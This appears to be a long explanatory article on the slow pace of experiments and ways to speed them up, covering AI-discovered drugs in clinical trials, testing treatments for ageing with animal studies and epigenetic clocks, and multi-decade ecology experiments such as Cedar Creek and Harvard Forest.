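David Shaywitz, a co-author of a 2026 review of AI in drug development, argues in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AI does especially well when it has enough relevant observations, a clear goal and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting protein shapes met those conditions because biologists had spent decades determining shapes by experiment. Data on cells are also plentiful, but researchers often don't know how a change in a cell relates to what happens to a patient.

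### Where models already replace trials

Simulation works best when researchers can measure each part of the process quickly and accurately. The standard example is the concentration of a drug in the blood. If the body removes half of a drug every day, someone who takes a pill daily will build up to twice the level that the first pill produced:

Final level ÷ level after first dose = 1 ÷ (1 − ½^(dosing interval ÷ half-life))

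The *half-life* is the time the body takes to remove half the drug. With a half-life of one day, the level comes within 3% of its maximum after five days. With a half-life of 30 days, the drug builds up to 44 times the first level, which takes about five months. In both cases, researchers can measure the half-life in a short study and calculate the level after a year, if the body keeps removing the drug at the same rate. Errors also matter much less than in the amyloid example, because the body removes more of the drug when there is more of it, so the level settles instead of drifting further from the prediction each year.

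Regulators rely on such calculations. In 2018 the FDA approved a larger dose of the cancer drug nivolumab every four weeks as an alternative to smaller doses every two weeks. It relied mainly on models of the drug's concentration and of how concentration relates to benefit and harm, and did not require a new trial to measure survival. The FDA could avoid waiting for such a trial because earlier trials had already shown how nivolumab affects patients.

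Models of blood sugar have a similar advantage, since sugar levels respond to food and insulin within hours. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Learned models also do well over such short periods. The University of Melbourne's *AI tool creates ‘digital twins’ of patients to predict their future health* describes a language model that predicted magnesium levels, oxygen saturation and breathing rate over 24 hours for 35,131 patients in intensive care. The model was more accurate than 14 others, and the researchers needed only one further day of each patient's records to check it.

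Models of drug concentration could settle part of Trefethen's worry about daily preventive drugs by showing whether a drug will build up in the body. They cannot predict how ten years at that concentration would affect the brain.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By late 2026, no drug that AI had discovered had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Its list includes three in late-stage testing or under review. The table adds a fourth, from Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

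| Drug | Disease | Results in people | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks in 69–71% of patients, compared with 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Lung capacity rose by 98 mL in 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials under way | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
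| VRG50635 | ALS | Failed in an early trial | None |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. Chu reported in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that it also beat deucravacitinib, an approved drug that acts on the same protein, in a direct comparison. It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of physics simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib can more fairly be credited to AI, which selected both the protein to target and the molecule. But its phase 2 result comes from only 71 patients, split between placebo and three dosing schedules.

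As a group, AI-discovered drugs seem to do better in early safety trials than in tests of whether they work. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes in 24 completed phase 1 trials of these drugs, but only four successes in ten phase 2 trials. Conventional drugs succeed in phase 2 at a broadly similar rate, and ten trials are too few to show a difference. The review that Shaywitz co-wrote calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports the review's finding that AI-derived drugs face the same obstacle in phase 2 as any others.

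Shaywitz and colleagues also modelled which improvement would help most, and found that it was a higher success rate in clinical trials, particularly in phase 2. Most AI work still goes into the earlier search for molecules, where data are plentiful.

None of the drugs in the table has avoided the usual trials. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial began treating patients in September 2026 and plans to enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results are not due for about 37 months. Faster recruitment and analysis could cut much of the other 25 months. Skipping the year of treatment would require a model that predicts how scarred lungs change over a year on a drug that works in a new way. This trial will supply some of the first data for building such a model.

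## Testing treatments for ageing

A year of treatment can show whether a drug helps people with scarred lungs, but testing whether a drug slows ageing could take decades, because the most direct evidence would be that people who take it live longer. *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026) reports that no treatment for ageing has yet passed rigorous tests and won approval. Most of the evidence so far comes from animals that live much shorter lives than people.

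### Species with shorter lives

| Species | Typical lifespan | Length of a lifespan study |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2–3 weeks | 1–2 months |
| Turquoise killifish | 4–6 months | Up to a year |
| Mouse | 28–30 months | 3–4 years |
| Large dog | 10–12 years | 3 years per dog, starting in middle age |
| Rhesus macaque | About 25 years | Up to 30 years |
| Human | About 80 years | Decades |

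Worms age about 50 times faster than mice, and robots can monitor them cheaply. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes a project that aims to test a million treatments on worms within a few years for less than $5 million. A single lifespan study in mice costs $100,000 to $300,000.

But worms are very unlike people. The diabetes drug acarbose, which lengthens the lives of male mice, acts on digestion in a way that has no clear parallel in worms. Almost none of an adult worm's cells divide, so worms are of little use for studying cancer. By the end of 2024 a US programme had tested 77 compounds on worms, and 27 of them lengthened life in at least one strain, according to *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*. Austad and colleagues think there are too few data to estimate how often such drugs also work in mice.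 Killifish are a compromise, because they are vertebrates with organs more like those of people, and experiments on them still produce results within a year.

Nobody knows how well results in mice predict results in people, either. To find out, researchers would need to measure the effects of several drugs on lifespan in both species, much as they need several completed trials to validate a surrogate endpoint. So far nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people.

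Monkeys are closer relatives of humans, but studying them takes decades. Between 1987 and 2017, two American groups tested whether rhesus macaques live longer if they eat less. The monkeys that ate less lived longer in one study but not in the other, probably because the groups fed and treated their control animals differently. It is still unclear whether eating less extends the monkeys' lives, and a better-designed study could take another thirty years.

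### The Interventions Testing Program

The most reliable evidence in mice comes from the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Laboratory mice usually come from inbred strains, so a drug may appear to slow ageing when it only corrects a weakness specific to one strain. The ITP uses genetically varied mice, bred from four strains, and tests every drug at three sites, in Maine, Michigan and Texas. Each study uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one site produces no data. It takes three to four years from birth until at least 90% of the mice have died.

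Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in these studies. The best single drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs. It raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Rapamycin and acarbose together raised it by 29% in males. Nine of the 14 treatments worked only in males, and researchers do not know why.

*Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that about 25% of the 62 drugs tested had positive effects. Austad and colleagues put the success rate at about 15% for the first dose tested. Their figure probably excludes drugs that worked only at a dose tested later. At 15%, a laboratory that tested one drug at a time would need about seven attempts, or 23 years, to find one that worked. The ITP avoids most of that delay by starting tests of new drugs every year.

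About 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented cancer could lengthen their lives considerably. Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent cancer. At 22 months, before most of the mice would have died, those on rapamycin had less of nine of the ten kinds of age-related damage that researchers assessed. Five of these differences were statistically significant.

Rapamycin also works about as well when mice start taking it in late middle age. With a supply of mice that are already 20 months old, researchers could get a result in 16 to 28 months instead of three to four years. But starting late can change a drug's effect. When treatment began at 16 months, canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, lengthened males' lives and shortened females' lives.

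### Rapamycin in dogs

Pet dogs share their owners' homes, get good medical care and develop many of the same diseases as people in old age. The Dog Aging Project, a large American study, is testing rapamycin in a randomised trial called TRIAD. The target is 580 healthy dogs that are at least seven years old and weigh between 44 and 120 pounds (20 to 54 kg), according to the Colorado Veterinary Medical Association's *Can Rapamycin Slow Aging in Dogs?* Larger dogs generally age faster, which helps the trial produce results sooner.

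In the TRIAD trial, owners give their dogs rapamycin or a placebo every week for a year, and vets examine the dogs seven times over three years, according to the Dog Aging Project's *Inside TRIAD*. The trial has 80% power to detect a 9% change in lifespan. Two smaller trials, lasting ten weeks and six months, found no significant side effects.

TRIAD has no result on lifespan yet. It began enrolling dogs in 2021, and the organisers hoped to finish enrolment by the end of 2026 and the trial by 2029, according to Urban Dog NYC's *Dogs Wanted for The Dog Aging Project’s TRIAD Program*. Each dog needs only three years of follow-up, so the trial could have ended in about 2025 if the team had enrolled all the dogs in one year.

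### The TAME trial

The best-known plan for a trial in people is Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME). Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for more than 60 years. *The TAME Trial*, from the American Federation for Aging Research, describes a six-year study of about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions.

TAME would shorten the wait by counting diseases as well as deaths. Its *composite endpoint* is the first appearance of any of several common illnesses of old age, such as heart disease, cancer or dementia. If metformin reduced the rate of these events by a fifth, the trial would need about 630 of them for 80% power. Three thousand people observed for six years would have that many if 3.5% of them had an event each year. Deaths alone would probably be too few, because trial volunteers tend to be healthier than others of their age.

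A drug that prevented only heart disease could reduce the endpoint's total without slowing ageing, so the investigators would have to check whether the drug delayed several of the diseases. Metformin may also be the wrong drug to test. It did not lengthen life in the ITP's mice, and Austad and colleagues suggest that scientists choosing today might prefer a drug like canagliflozin.

The FDA accepted the design of TAME, a proposed trial of metformin against ageing, and by 2019 the organisers had raised much of the money, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. The trial has still not started. It would cost about $50 million, and metformin's patent has expired, so no company stands to profit. If TAME had begun in 2019, six years of follow-up would be over by now.

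Funding for the field is growing, however. Leslie reports that in February 2026 the US agency ARPA-H awarded contracts worth up to $144 million for clinical studies of treatments for ageing, almost three times the cost of TAME.

### How epigenetic clocks work

A faster trial would need a measure of ageing that changes within months. The leading candidates are *epigenetic clocks*, which use chemical tags called methyl groups that cells attach to their DNA. The tags help control which genes are active, and their pattern changes with age. A laboratory measures what share of the DNA in a blood sample carries a tag at each of many sites, and a formula combines the results:

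Clock reading = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₙmₙ

Each m is the share of DNA that is tagged at one site, and each b is a weight that a computer has fitted to data from people whose age or health is known.

Researchers trained first-generation epigenetic clocks, such as Horvath's and Hannum's, to predict a person's age in years. This makes them poor tools for testing drugs, because a perfect clock of this kind would give the same reading for a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one, and no treatment could change that reading.

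Later clocks predict health instead. PhenoAge uses methylation patterns chosen because they give similar information to death records and nine blood measurements from 9,926 people, who were followed for up to 23 years. GrimAge uses eight blood proteins and smoking history to predict the risk of death. DunedinPACE estimates how fast someone is currently ageing. Its developers tracked 19 measures of health in 817 New Zealanders of the same age, examining them at 26, 32, 38 and 45, and trained the clock to identify those who had declined fastest. A reading of 1 means one year of biological ageing per calendar year.

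Austad and colleagues compare measures of accumulated ageing to a car's odometer and measures of the current rate of ageing to its speedometer. A treatment could change the speedometer reading soon after it began, but a difference on the odometer would take years to build up.

### What calorie restriction did to the clocks

CALERIE was the first randomised trial of calorie restriction in healthy people who were not obese. Its investigators asked 145 people to eat 25% fewer calories for two years, while another 75 ate as they liked. The participants were 38 years old on average, and the first group cut their calories by about 12%. In *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023) later applied several DNA methylation clocks, which estimate biological ageing, to stored blood from 197 of the participants.

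| Clock | What it estimates | Effect of eating less |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge | Accumulated ageing | No clear change |
| GrimAge | Accumulated ageing | No clear change |
| DunedinPACE | Current pace of ageing | 2–3% slower |

These results do not necessarily conflict. People who aged 2–3% more slowly for two years would end up two to three weeks younger than they would otherwise have been. PhenoAge could not have detected such a small difference, because its margin of error was probably more than half a year.

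*Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis*, another analysis of the same trial, found that eating less had shifted methylation towards an older pattern at sites where it normally changes with age. This finding is harder to reconcile with the others.

Waziry and colleagues estimate from other cohorts that ageing 2–3% more slowly could reduce the risk of death by as much as 10–15%. But people in those cohorts differed naturally in their pace of ageing, and slower ageing caused by dieting may not have the same effect. A trial would have to record between 1,200 and 2,800 deaths to detect a benefit of that size. The CALERIE trial had 220 participants, most of whom should live for another 40 years.

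### Why no clock is an accepted surrogate

Different epigenetic clocks often give different results for the same treatment. In *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown a benefit, including an eight-week lifestyle programme with 19 people and a vitamin trial with 14. They applied 11 more clocks to each study, and none showed a significant change in the same direction. If 12 unrelated clocks were used to test a treatment with no effect, at least one would show a significant benefit 26% of the time. Real clocks overlap, so the figure would be somewhat lower, but researchers who report only the clock with the best result will often report chance results.

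Some of the disagreement is measurement noise. Retesting the same person can change an older clock's reading by 0.9 to 2.4 years. Newer versions reduce this to between 0.3 and 0.8 years. Borrus and colleagues trust a result more when the newer versions respond, when clocks trained on mortality or pace of ageing respond, and when several clocks change together.

Even agreement between clocks does not prove that ageing has changed. In 30 patients who had major surgery, PhenoAge, GrimAge and DunedinPACE all rose within a day. Earlier research found that such increases are reversible. The clocks evidently respond to temporary stress or inflammation as well as to lasting changes, so a drug could improve the reading by temporarily reducing inflammation.

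*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 16 clocks and data from 51 studies of treatments that might slow ageing. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one, while first-generation clocks moved in no consistent direction. The second version of GrimAge responded to eight of 14 drug treatments but only one of 15 lifestyle changes, whereas DunedinPACE responded to eight of those lifestyle changes. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, a testing company that supplied part of the data.

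An ageing clock that responds to treatment is not yet a surrogate endpoint. Sehgal and colleagues point out that nobody has established how large a change must be to matter to a patient, or whether short-term changes lead to longer or healthier lives. These studies measured people before and after treatment, and most ended too soon to count deaths.

### Biomarkers that cannot be gamed

Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for doubling the human lifespan might be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. With a biomarker that avoided this problem, researchers could test one drug after another in months.

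A drug could easily lower the readings of today's ageing clocks without slowing ageing. GrimAge partly reflects the marks that smoking leaves on DNA, so a drug that erased those marks would lower the reading even if it did nothing for the lungs. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study that found no existing clock was especially rich in methylation sites that affect health or lifespan. An AI system that searched millions of compounds for the largest fall in a clock's reading would probably find many that changed only the reading.

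A better understanding of ageing could produce a better biomarker. But to prove that changing the biomarker lengthens life, researchers would have to change it in some people and wait to see whether they outlived the others. Every existing ageing clock was trained on data from people who aged without any proven treatment, so those data contain no examples of successful treatment.

### Checking biomarkers in mice

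Researchers can already learn from both successful and failed treatments in mice. Austad and colleagues propose 12 *aging rate indicators*, bodily changes that many kinds of slow-ageing mice share. Most of the data come from mice that began treatment at four months and were examined at 12 months. If researchers can use the indicators to distinguish drugs that work from drugs that do not, testing could become four times faster and 20 times cheaper.

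Austad and colleagues also describe a machine-learning model that predicts lifespan from 1,051 measurements in blood. Its developers trained it on untreated mice and mice given four of five treatments that lengthen life, then tested it on mice given the fifth, repeating this for each treatment. In males, it correctly predicted longer life every time. But it also predicted longer life for females on two drugs that do not lengthen their lives, so the chemical changes it detects do not always mean a longer life. The developers have not shown that it can identify drugs that fail in both sexes. The ITP has stored tissue from treated mice since 2015, which might allow such a test without another three-year wait.

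Even an imperfect test could help researchers decide which drugs to study. Suppose that 15 of every 100 candidates work, and that a test passes 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. It would select 29 drugs, 12 of which work, raising the success rate from 15% to 41%. Each selected drug would still need a full lifespan study.

### Trials in the very old

A trial that measures deaths can be fairly short if the participants are very old. Roughly one in ten people aged 85 dies within a year. If a drug immediately reduced that rate by a fifth, a trial of 3,500 people would have enough deaths to detect the effect in about two years. The investment bank Stifel (2025) estimates that a mortality trial in older patients could cost less than $100 million if the drug worked.

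A drug that only slowed ageing would take longer to show a benefit. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If a drug slowed ageing by a fifth, someone who took it for five years would age by only four.

| Time on the drug | Years of ageing avoided | Reduction in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 2% |
| 5 years | 1 | 8% |
| 10 years | 2 | 16% |
| 20 years | 4 | 29% |

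Over a five-year trial, the average reduction in mortality would be about 4%, and investigators would need about 17,000 deaths to detect it. VESALIUS-CV, a trial with more than 12,000 participants, recorded 973 deaths. In a ten-year trial, they would need about 4,200 deaths.

Mice that started rapamycin late in life gained about as much lifespan as mice that started young. They should have gained much less if the drug only slowed further ageing, which suggests that it also reduces risks that have already built up. If people responded in the same way, a trial in 85-year-olds could succeed within a few years. If the trial failed, the drug might still work in people who start at 50.

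### Stored blood from past trials

Researchers could use some old trials to test ageing clocks without new follow-up. They would need trials that reduced deaths, recorded them for years and kept blood cells from before and during treatment. They could then run today's clocks on the samples and see whether the treatments that improved the readings most also saved the most lives. *The CALERIE™ Genomic Data Resource* already lets scientists try new clocks on a finished trial, although CALERIE is far too small to link the clocks to deaths.

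The main limitation is that past trials tested treatments for particular diseases. A blood-pressure drug might prevent fatal strokes without slowing ageing, in which case a good ageing clock would correctly show no change. If a clock did predict deaths across many such trials, that would be the best evidence yet that its readings matter, but they might still be misleading for a drug like rapamycin, which works differently.

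## Long-running field experiments in ecology and the ways to shorten them

Some ecological experiments have lasted longer than any human life. In 1856 John Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert began to spread different fertilisers on plots of an old hay meadow at Rothamsted, an estate north of London, to find out which would produce the most hay. They learned this from the first harvests, and within a few years they also noticed that different plants were taking over on different plots. Their successors still fertilise and mow the plots, known as Park Grass. About 40 plant species grow on the plots that have never had fertiliser, but only a few survive on those that get no lime and a lot of ammonium sulphate, which makes the soil acid.

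Later scientists have used Park Grass to answer questions its founders could not have asked. Air pollution also adds nitrogen to soil, and this pollution has fallen in Britain since about 1990. In 2015 Jonathan Storkey and colleagues reported that plots at Park Grass had regained species since 1991, so at least some of the damage is reversible. Rothamsted also stores around 300,000 old samples of crops and soil. In 2005 Sarah Bearchell and colleagues applied new laboratory methods to wheat from this archive, which let them trace the DNA of two fungal diseases back to 1844 without waiting for a new experiment. They found that the balance between the two diseases had followed sulphur pollution.

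The United States has had a network of such experiments, the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network, since 1980. In *Past, Present, and Future Roles of Long-Term Experiments in the LTER Network*, Knapp, Smith and colleagues (2012) counted 239 long-term experiments, defined as those lasting more than six years, at the network's 26 sites. Fewer than a tenth had lasted more than 30 years.

### What sets the pace

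Most field experiments include only one harvest or breeding season a year, and a generation can take much longer. Adult trees and other perennial plants may survive for decades in conditions that kill their seedlings, and buried seeds can replace adults that die. A population may therefore look healthy long after it has stopped reproducing.

Soils change slowly too. At Hubbard Brook, an LTER forest in New Hampshire, researchers needed 40 years of continuous measurements to work out how much calcium the soil had lost to acid rain. At Konza Prairie in Kansas, ecologists burn some areas every year and others every 20 years, so they must wait two decades after the first fire to see the effect of a second in the areas burned less often.

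Droughts come at irregular intervals. Suppose a severe drought strikes a region once in 20 years on average. A five-year experiment has a 23% chance of including one, and an experiment would have to run for 58 years to have a 95% chance. With twenty experiments in regions with unrelated weather, there would be the same chance that at least one includes a severe drought within three years.

### Two types of grass that switched places

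Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme that sometimes binds oxygen instead, which wastes energy. In most plants, known as C3 plants, extra carbon dioxide reduces this waste and speeds up growth. C4 plants, which include maize and many prairie grasses, already concentrate the gas inside their leaves, so more of it should help them much less. Experiments in pots and fields had supported this prediction, but most lasted three years or less. Modellers built the difference into their forecasts of future vegetation.

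*Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2* (Reich, Hobbie and colleagues, 2018) reports a 20-year experiment on 88 plots at Cedar Creek, a Long-Term Ecological Research site in Minnesota. Each plot contained either C3 or C4 grasses. In half of the plots, pipes raised the carbon dioxide concentration by 180 parts per million. The table shows the effect on the plants' total weight, including roots.

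| Years of treatment | C3 grasses | C4 grasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | about 20% more | 2% less |
| 6–10 | about 20% more | about 7% more |
| 11–15 | 10% more | about 7% more |
| 16–20 | 2% less | 31% more |

A team that stopped after ten years would have confirmed the textbook. The reversal became clear only after about 12.

Changes in the soil explain part of the change in growth. Microbes release nitrogen from dead plant matter, and over time extra carbon dioxide increased this release under C4 grasses and reduced it under C3 grasses, for reasons that are still unknown. The nitrogen supply seems to have changed roughly in step with growth, so measuring it might not have given much early warning.

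Wolf and Ziska argued that the particular soil and species could explain the reversal. In *Response to comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"* (2018), Reich's team agreed, but replied that the result still undermines a rule based only on how plants photosynthesise. Both points seem right, because eight grass species on one sandy soil are enough to show that the rule can fail, but not how often it does.

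An experiment at Cedar Creek produced a second reversal. Added nitrogen usually drives out plant species because a few fast-growing ones shade the rest. Reich, Mohanbabu and colleagues (2024), in *High CO2 dampens then amplifies N-induced diversity loss over 24 years*, tested whether extra carbon dioxide changes this, using 108 plots planted with 9 or 16 species.

| Period | Species lost to nitrogen, normal air | Species lost to nitrogen, extra carbon dioxide |
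|---|---|---|
| First 8 years | 13% | 5% |
| Last 8 years | 7% | 19% |

After ten years, the researchers reported that extra carbon dioxide had halved the loss, but by the end of the experiment it had nearly tripled the loss. Plants given both nitrogen and carbon dioxide eventually grew so much that they cast more shade, and big bluestem, a tall prairie grass, became dominant.

*The effect of diversity on disease reverses from dilution to amplification* reports another reversal there. Mixed planting at first reduced a rust fungus on big bluestem but increased it about two decades later. These three reversals are weaker evidence than reversals in three separate experiments would be, because they all come from one field with one history of weather, and only three of the six rings of plots receive extra carbon dioxide.

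### Soil that lost carbon in bursts

The soil at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts took even longer to show its full response. Warmer soil normally releases more carbon dioxide because microbes digest dead plant matter faster. This could speed up global warming. Since 1991, researchers have used buried cables to keep six forest plots 5 °C warmer than their surroundings. Six control plots have the same cables without power, to account for the soil disturbance from burying them, and another six have no cables.

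Melillo, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term pattern and magnitude of soil carbon feedback to the climate system*, describe four phases over 26 years:

| Years | Extra carbon lost from the warmed soil |
|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | About three-quarters of the total |
| 2001–2007 | None that they could measure |
| 2008–2013 | About a quarter of the total |
| 2014–2016 | None that they could measure |

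Over 26 years, the soil lost a total of 1,510 grams of carbon per square metre, or 17% of the carbon originally in the top 60 centimetres. Extrapolating from the average loss in the first decade would have given almost twice that amount. A researcher who looked only at the next seven years might have concluded that the soil had adjusted to the warmth and the losses were over.

Variations in weather did not explain the phases. Melillo and colleagues think that the microbes first used up the most easily digested carbon. In their account, the microbes' numbers then fell and the mix of species changed during the long pause, until the new community began to break down tougher material such as lignin, which makes wood stiff.

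The pattern of carbon loss is more certain than the total. The researchers separated the microbes' carbon dioxide from that of tree roots using a model based on measurements from a single season in 2009. When they measured the soil carbon directly, they found a 31% loss from the surface layer of dead leaves and other organic matter, but no clear change in the top 30 centimetres of mineral soil beneath.

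### Diversity effects that grew

A short experiment can also misjudge the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. In 2001 David Tilman and colleagues reported on another Cedar Creek experiment, in which plots with 16 plant species held 2.7 times as much plant matter as plots with one, an advantage that had grown over seven years. Experiments in other grasslands and forests have since found that the advantage grows over time there too.

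Mohanbabu, Isbell and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated CO2 and N Gradually Weaken the Influence of Diversity*, analysed 25 years of data from the carbon dioxide experiment. Diversity's positive effect on growth strengthened over time in every treatment. In normal conditions, its effect on stability (how little growth varies from year to year) became 2.6 times as strong between the first five years and 2015–2019, then began to decline. With extra carbon dioxide or nitrogen, the effect on stability started out stronger, but by 2018–2022 it had fallen to two-thirds of its original strength. With both, it fell to about half.

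Stability is slow to study because it is defined over time. Mohanbabu and colleagues needed five harvests to calculate a single stability value, so they could not have seen even the start of a trend until several years later.

### How many years are enough

Cedar Creek and Harvard Forest are famous partly because their results were surprising. Cusser and colleagues tested how often short experiments mislead by cutting records from LTER experiments into every possible run of three or more consecutive years and comparing each run with the full record. The comparison was of how a treatment's effect on the abundance of a plant or animal changed over time. On average, an experiment had to last 9.7 years before every run of that length gave a consistent result. Nearly half needed ten years or more, and four out of 100 needed more than 20.

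In a typical record, about 12% of the runs showed a statistically significant trend that the full record did not support. Of the 122 records that met the basic requirements, 98 showed no steady growth or decline in the treatment's effect over their full length. So in most of these experiments, the extra years exposed false trends but did not uncover a real change that a shorter study would have missed. Cusser and colleagues could not detect a change that began after a record ended, and a straight-line trend would miss an effect that rose and then fell.

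Ecologists who count wild animals without running an experiment face a similar wait. White estimated that detecting a population trend takes 15.9 years on average, with 72% of populations needing at least ten years and 31% at least 20. Fish usually needed more than 20. Most of the differences came from how steep the trend was, how much numbers fluctuated, and how closely one year's count resembled the next. A species' lifespan and other biological traits hardly mattered, so a short-lived species with wildly varying numbers can take longer to assess than a long-lived one with steady numbers.

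Institutions cause some of the wait. White cites a study that found 11 years of counts were enough to show that the eastern North Pacific grey whale no longer needed endangered status. The authorities took another eight years to remove it from the list.

Counting more populations does not always make up for counting over fewer years. In 2022, governments agreed on targets for slowing the loss of wildlife by 2030. In *Global monitoring for biodiversity*, Leung and Gonzalez (2024) examined whether researchers could tell if the policies worked. They considered 62 groups of animals that seemed to be declining fast, such as the fish of Romania or the mammals of Panama, and assumed that conservation immediately stopped the average decline. Even if researchers then sampled thousands of populations, they could reliably detect the improvement in only 14 of the 62 groups.

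Sampling after the policy begins can measure the new trend very precisely, but nobody can be sure that anything improved without knowing how fast the animals were declining before. Leung and Gonzalez suggest more monitoring of populations that the policies have not yet reached. Governments could also accept 70% certainty instead of 95%, in which case about 250 populations per group would be enough to detect the improvement in roughly half of the groups.

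### Comparing places instead of waiting

An ecologist who wants to know how a forest will respond to 2 °C of warming can wait for the warming or study a forest that is already 2 °C warmer. In the second method, called *space-for-time substitution*, ecologists compare places that differ today to infer how one place would change over time. If it worked reliably, it could remove most of the wait. Many forecasts of where species will live in a warmer world already depend on it.

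Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change*, tested whether differences between warmer and cooler places can predict how warming affects ponderosa pine, a tree of western North America. They measured growth rings in 23 populations, fitted a model to the years 1900 to 1982, and used it to predict growth from 1982 to 2015, when the region warmed. Ponderosa pines grow faster in warmer places, so the comparison between places predicted that warming would increase growth. But in any one place, the trees grow more slowly in warmer years. Predictions based on each population's own past matched the measured growth well, while those based on the comparison between places got the direction of the change wrong.

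Comparing tree growth between places can give a wrong forecast because the trees in each place may have adapted to the local climate over many generations, or warm sites may differ in some other way, such as better soil. The error grows with longer forecasts. For the end of this century under high emissions, the comparison between places predicts that growth could increase by as much as 300%, whereas the trees' own history predicts a decline in most populations.

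Satellites now allow the same comparison worldwide. Yang and Anderegg (2026), in *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate*, used estimates of the weight of living trees from 2000 to 2019. This weight was typically about ten times as sensitive to temperature and rainfall across neighbouring places as across years, and the two sensitivities were almost unrelated. Under future climates, forecasts based on differences between places often showed losses, while those based on changes between years often showed gains, the opposite of the pine result.

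Twenty years of satellite data show how a forest responds to a warm or dry year, but that is too short a period to show one set of tree species replacing another. Differences between places reflect such replacement, but they also reflect differences in soil and history. It is therefore not obvious whether to believe a forecast based on the satellite record or one based on comparing places. A longer record would help to decide.

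The method does better with flowering dates. In *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients*, Silva-Cala, Rauschkolb and colleagues (2026) analysed volunteers' records of 23 European plant species at 7,341 sites between 1950 and 2022. For each extra degree, flowers opened about seven days earlier across places and about nine days earlier across years at the same place. The match varied between species, and at 6.5% of sites plants flowered later in warmer years.

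The two estimates matched well, but both would have predicted that flowering came only about a week earlier after 1985, when the temperature was 0.85 °C higher than before. For the species with records throughout the period, it came 26 days earlier on average. Other influences on flowering may explain the gap, or the mix of sites and species that volunteers recorded may have changed.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models* (Banet and Trexler, 2013) found that differences between sites predicted how a small fish responds to drought as well as past records did, and sometimes better. But in *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations*, a study of 39 mountain species in northern Europe, comparisons between sites and comparisons over time often gave conflicting results.

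Banet and Trexler suggest that the method works best where sites have similar species, animals can move easily between them, and populations respond quickly. Flowering dates meet the last condition because plants respond to a warm spring within weeks, but pines that have adapted to their own valley over thousands of years do not. The method is therefore least reliable for slow responses, where it would save the most time.

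A more modest use is to plan monitoring. In *Spatial Variation as a Tool for Inferring Temporal Variation*, Hammond and Kolasa (2014) studied 136 measurements from three aquatic ecosystems and found that the ones that varied more from place to place also tended to vary more over time. How many years of counts White's populations needed depended largely on how much they fluctuated, so a single survey of many places might give a rough idea of how long monitoring has to last.

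### Repeating one experiment at many sites

Another way to save time is to run the same experiment in many places at once. The best-known example is the Nutrient Network, which Elizabeth Borer, Eric Seabloom and other ecologists started in the 2000s. Researchers at more than 100 grasslands around the world add the same fertilisers to plots of the same size, and at many sites they fence some plots to keep grazing animals out.

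The network has been able to test very quickly whether a pattern is general. An old theory held that the number of plant species is highest in grasslands of medium productivity. In 2011 Peter Adler and colleagues compared 48 of the network's sites and found no consistent pattern of this kind. Another group disagreed in 2015, using a different set of grasslands, but the dispute was about sampling and statistics and did not require decades of waiting.

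Running an experiment at many sites can show that an effect is widespread, but does not make it build up any faster. In 2021 Seabloom and colleagues reported on 47 grasslands in 12 countries that had been fertilised for 5 to 11 years. Plants grew more and diversity fell at nearly every site, and both effects became stronger over the years.

In drought experiments, too, researchers can create a rare event instead of waiting for it, but they still need years to measure the effects of a drought that lasts years. An international team built roofs that blocked part of the rain at about 100 grasslands and shrublands, simulating droughts that would naturally occur once a century. In the first year, plant growth fell by 35% at the sites with the most extreme drought and by 21% at the others. In 2025 Timothy Ohlert and colleagues published the results of four years of treatment at 74 sites. Most sites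 had adjusted to the dry conditions, but where drought was extreme, the loss of plant growth in the fourth year was about 2.5 times that in the first.

### Evolution in a flask

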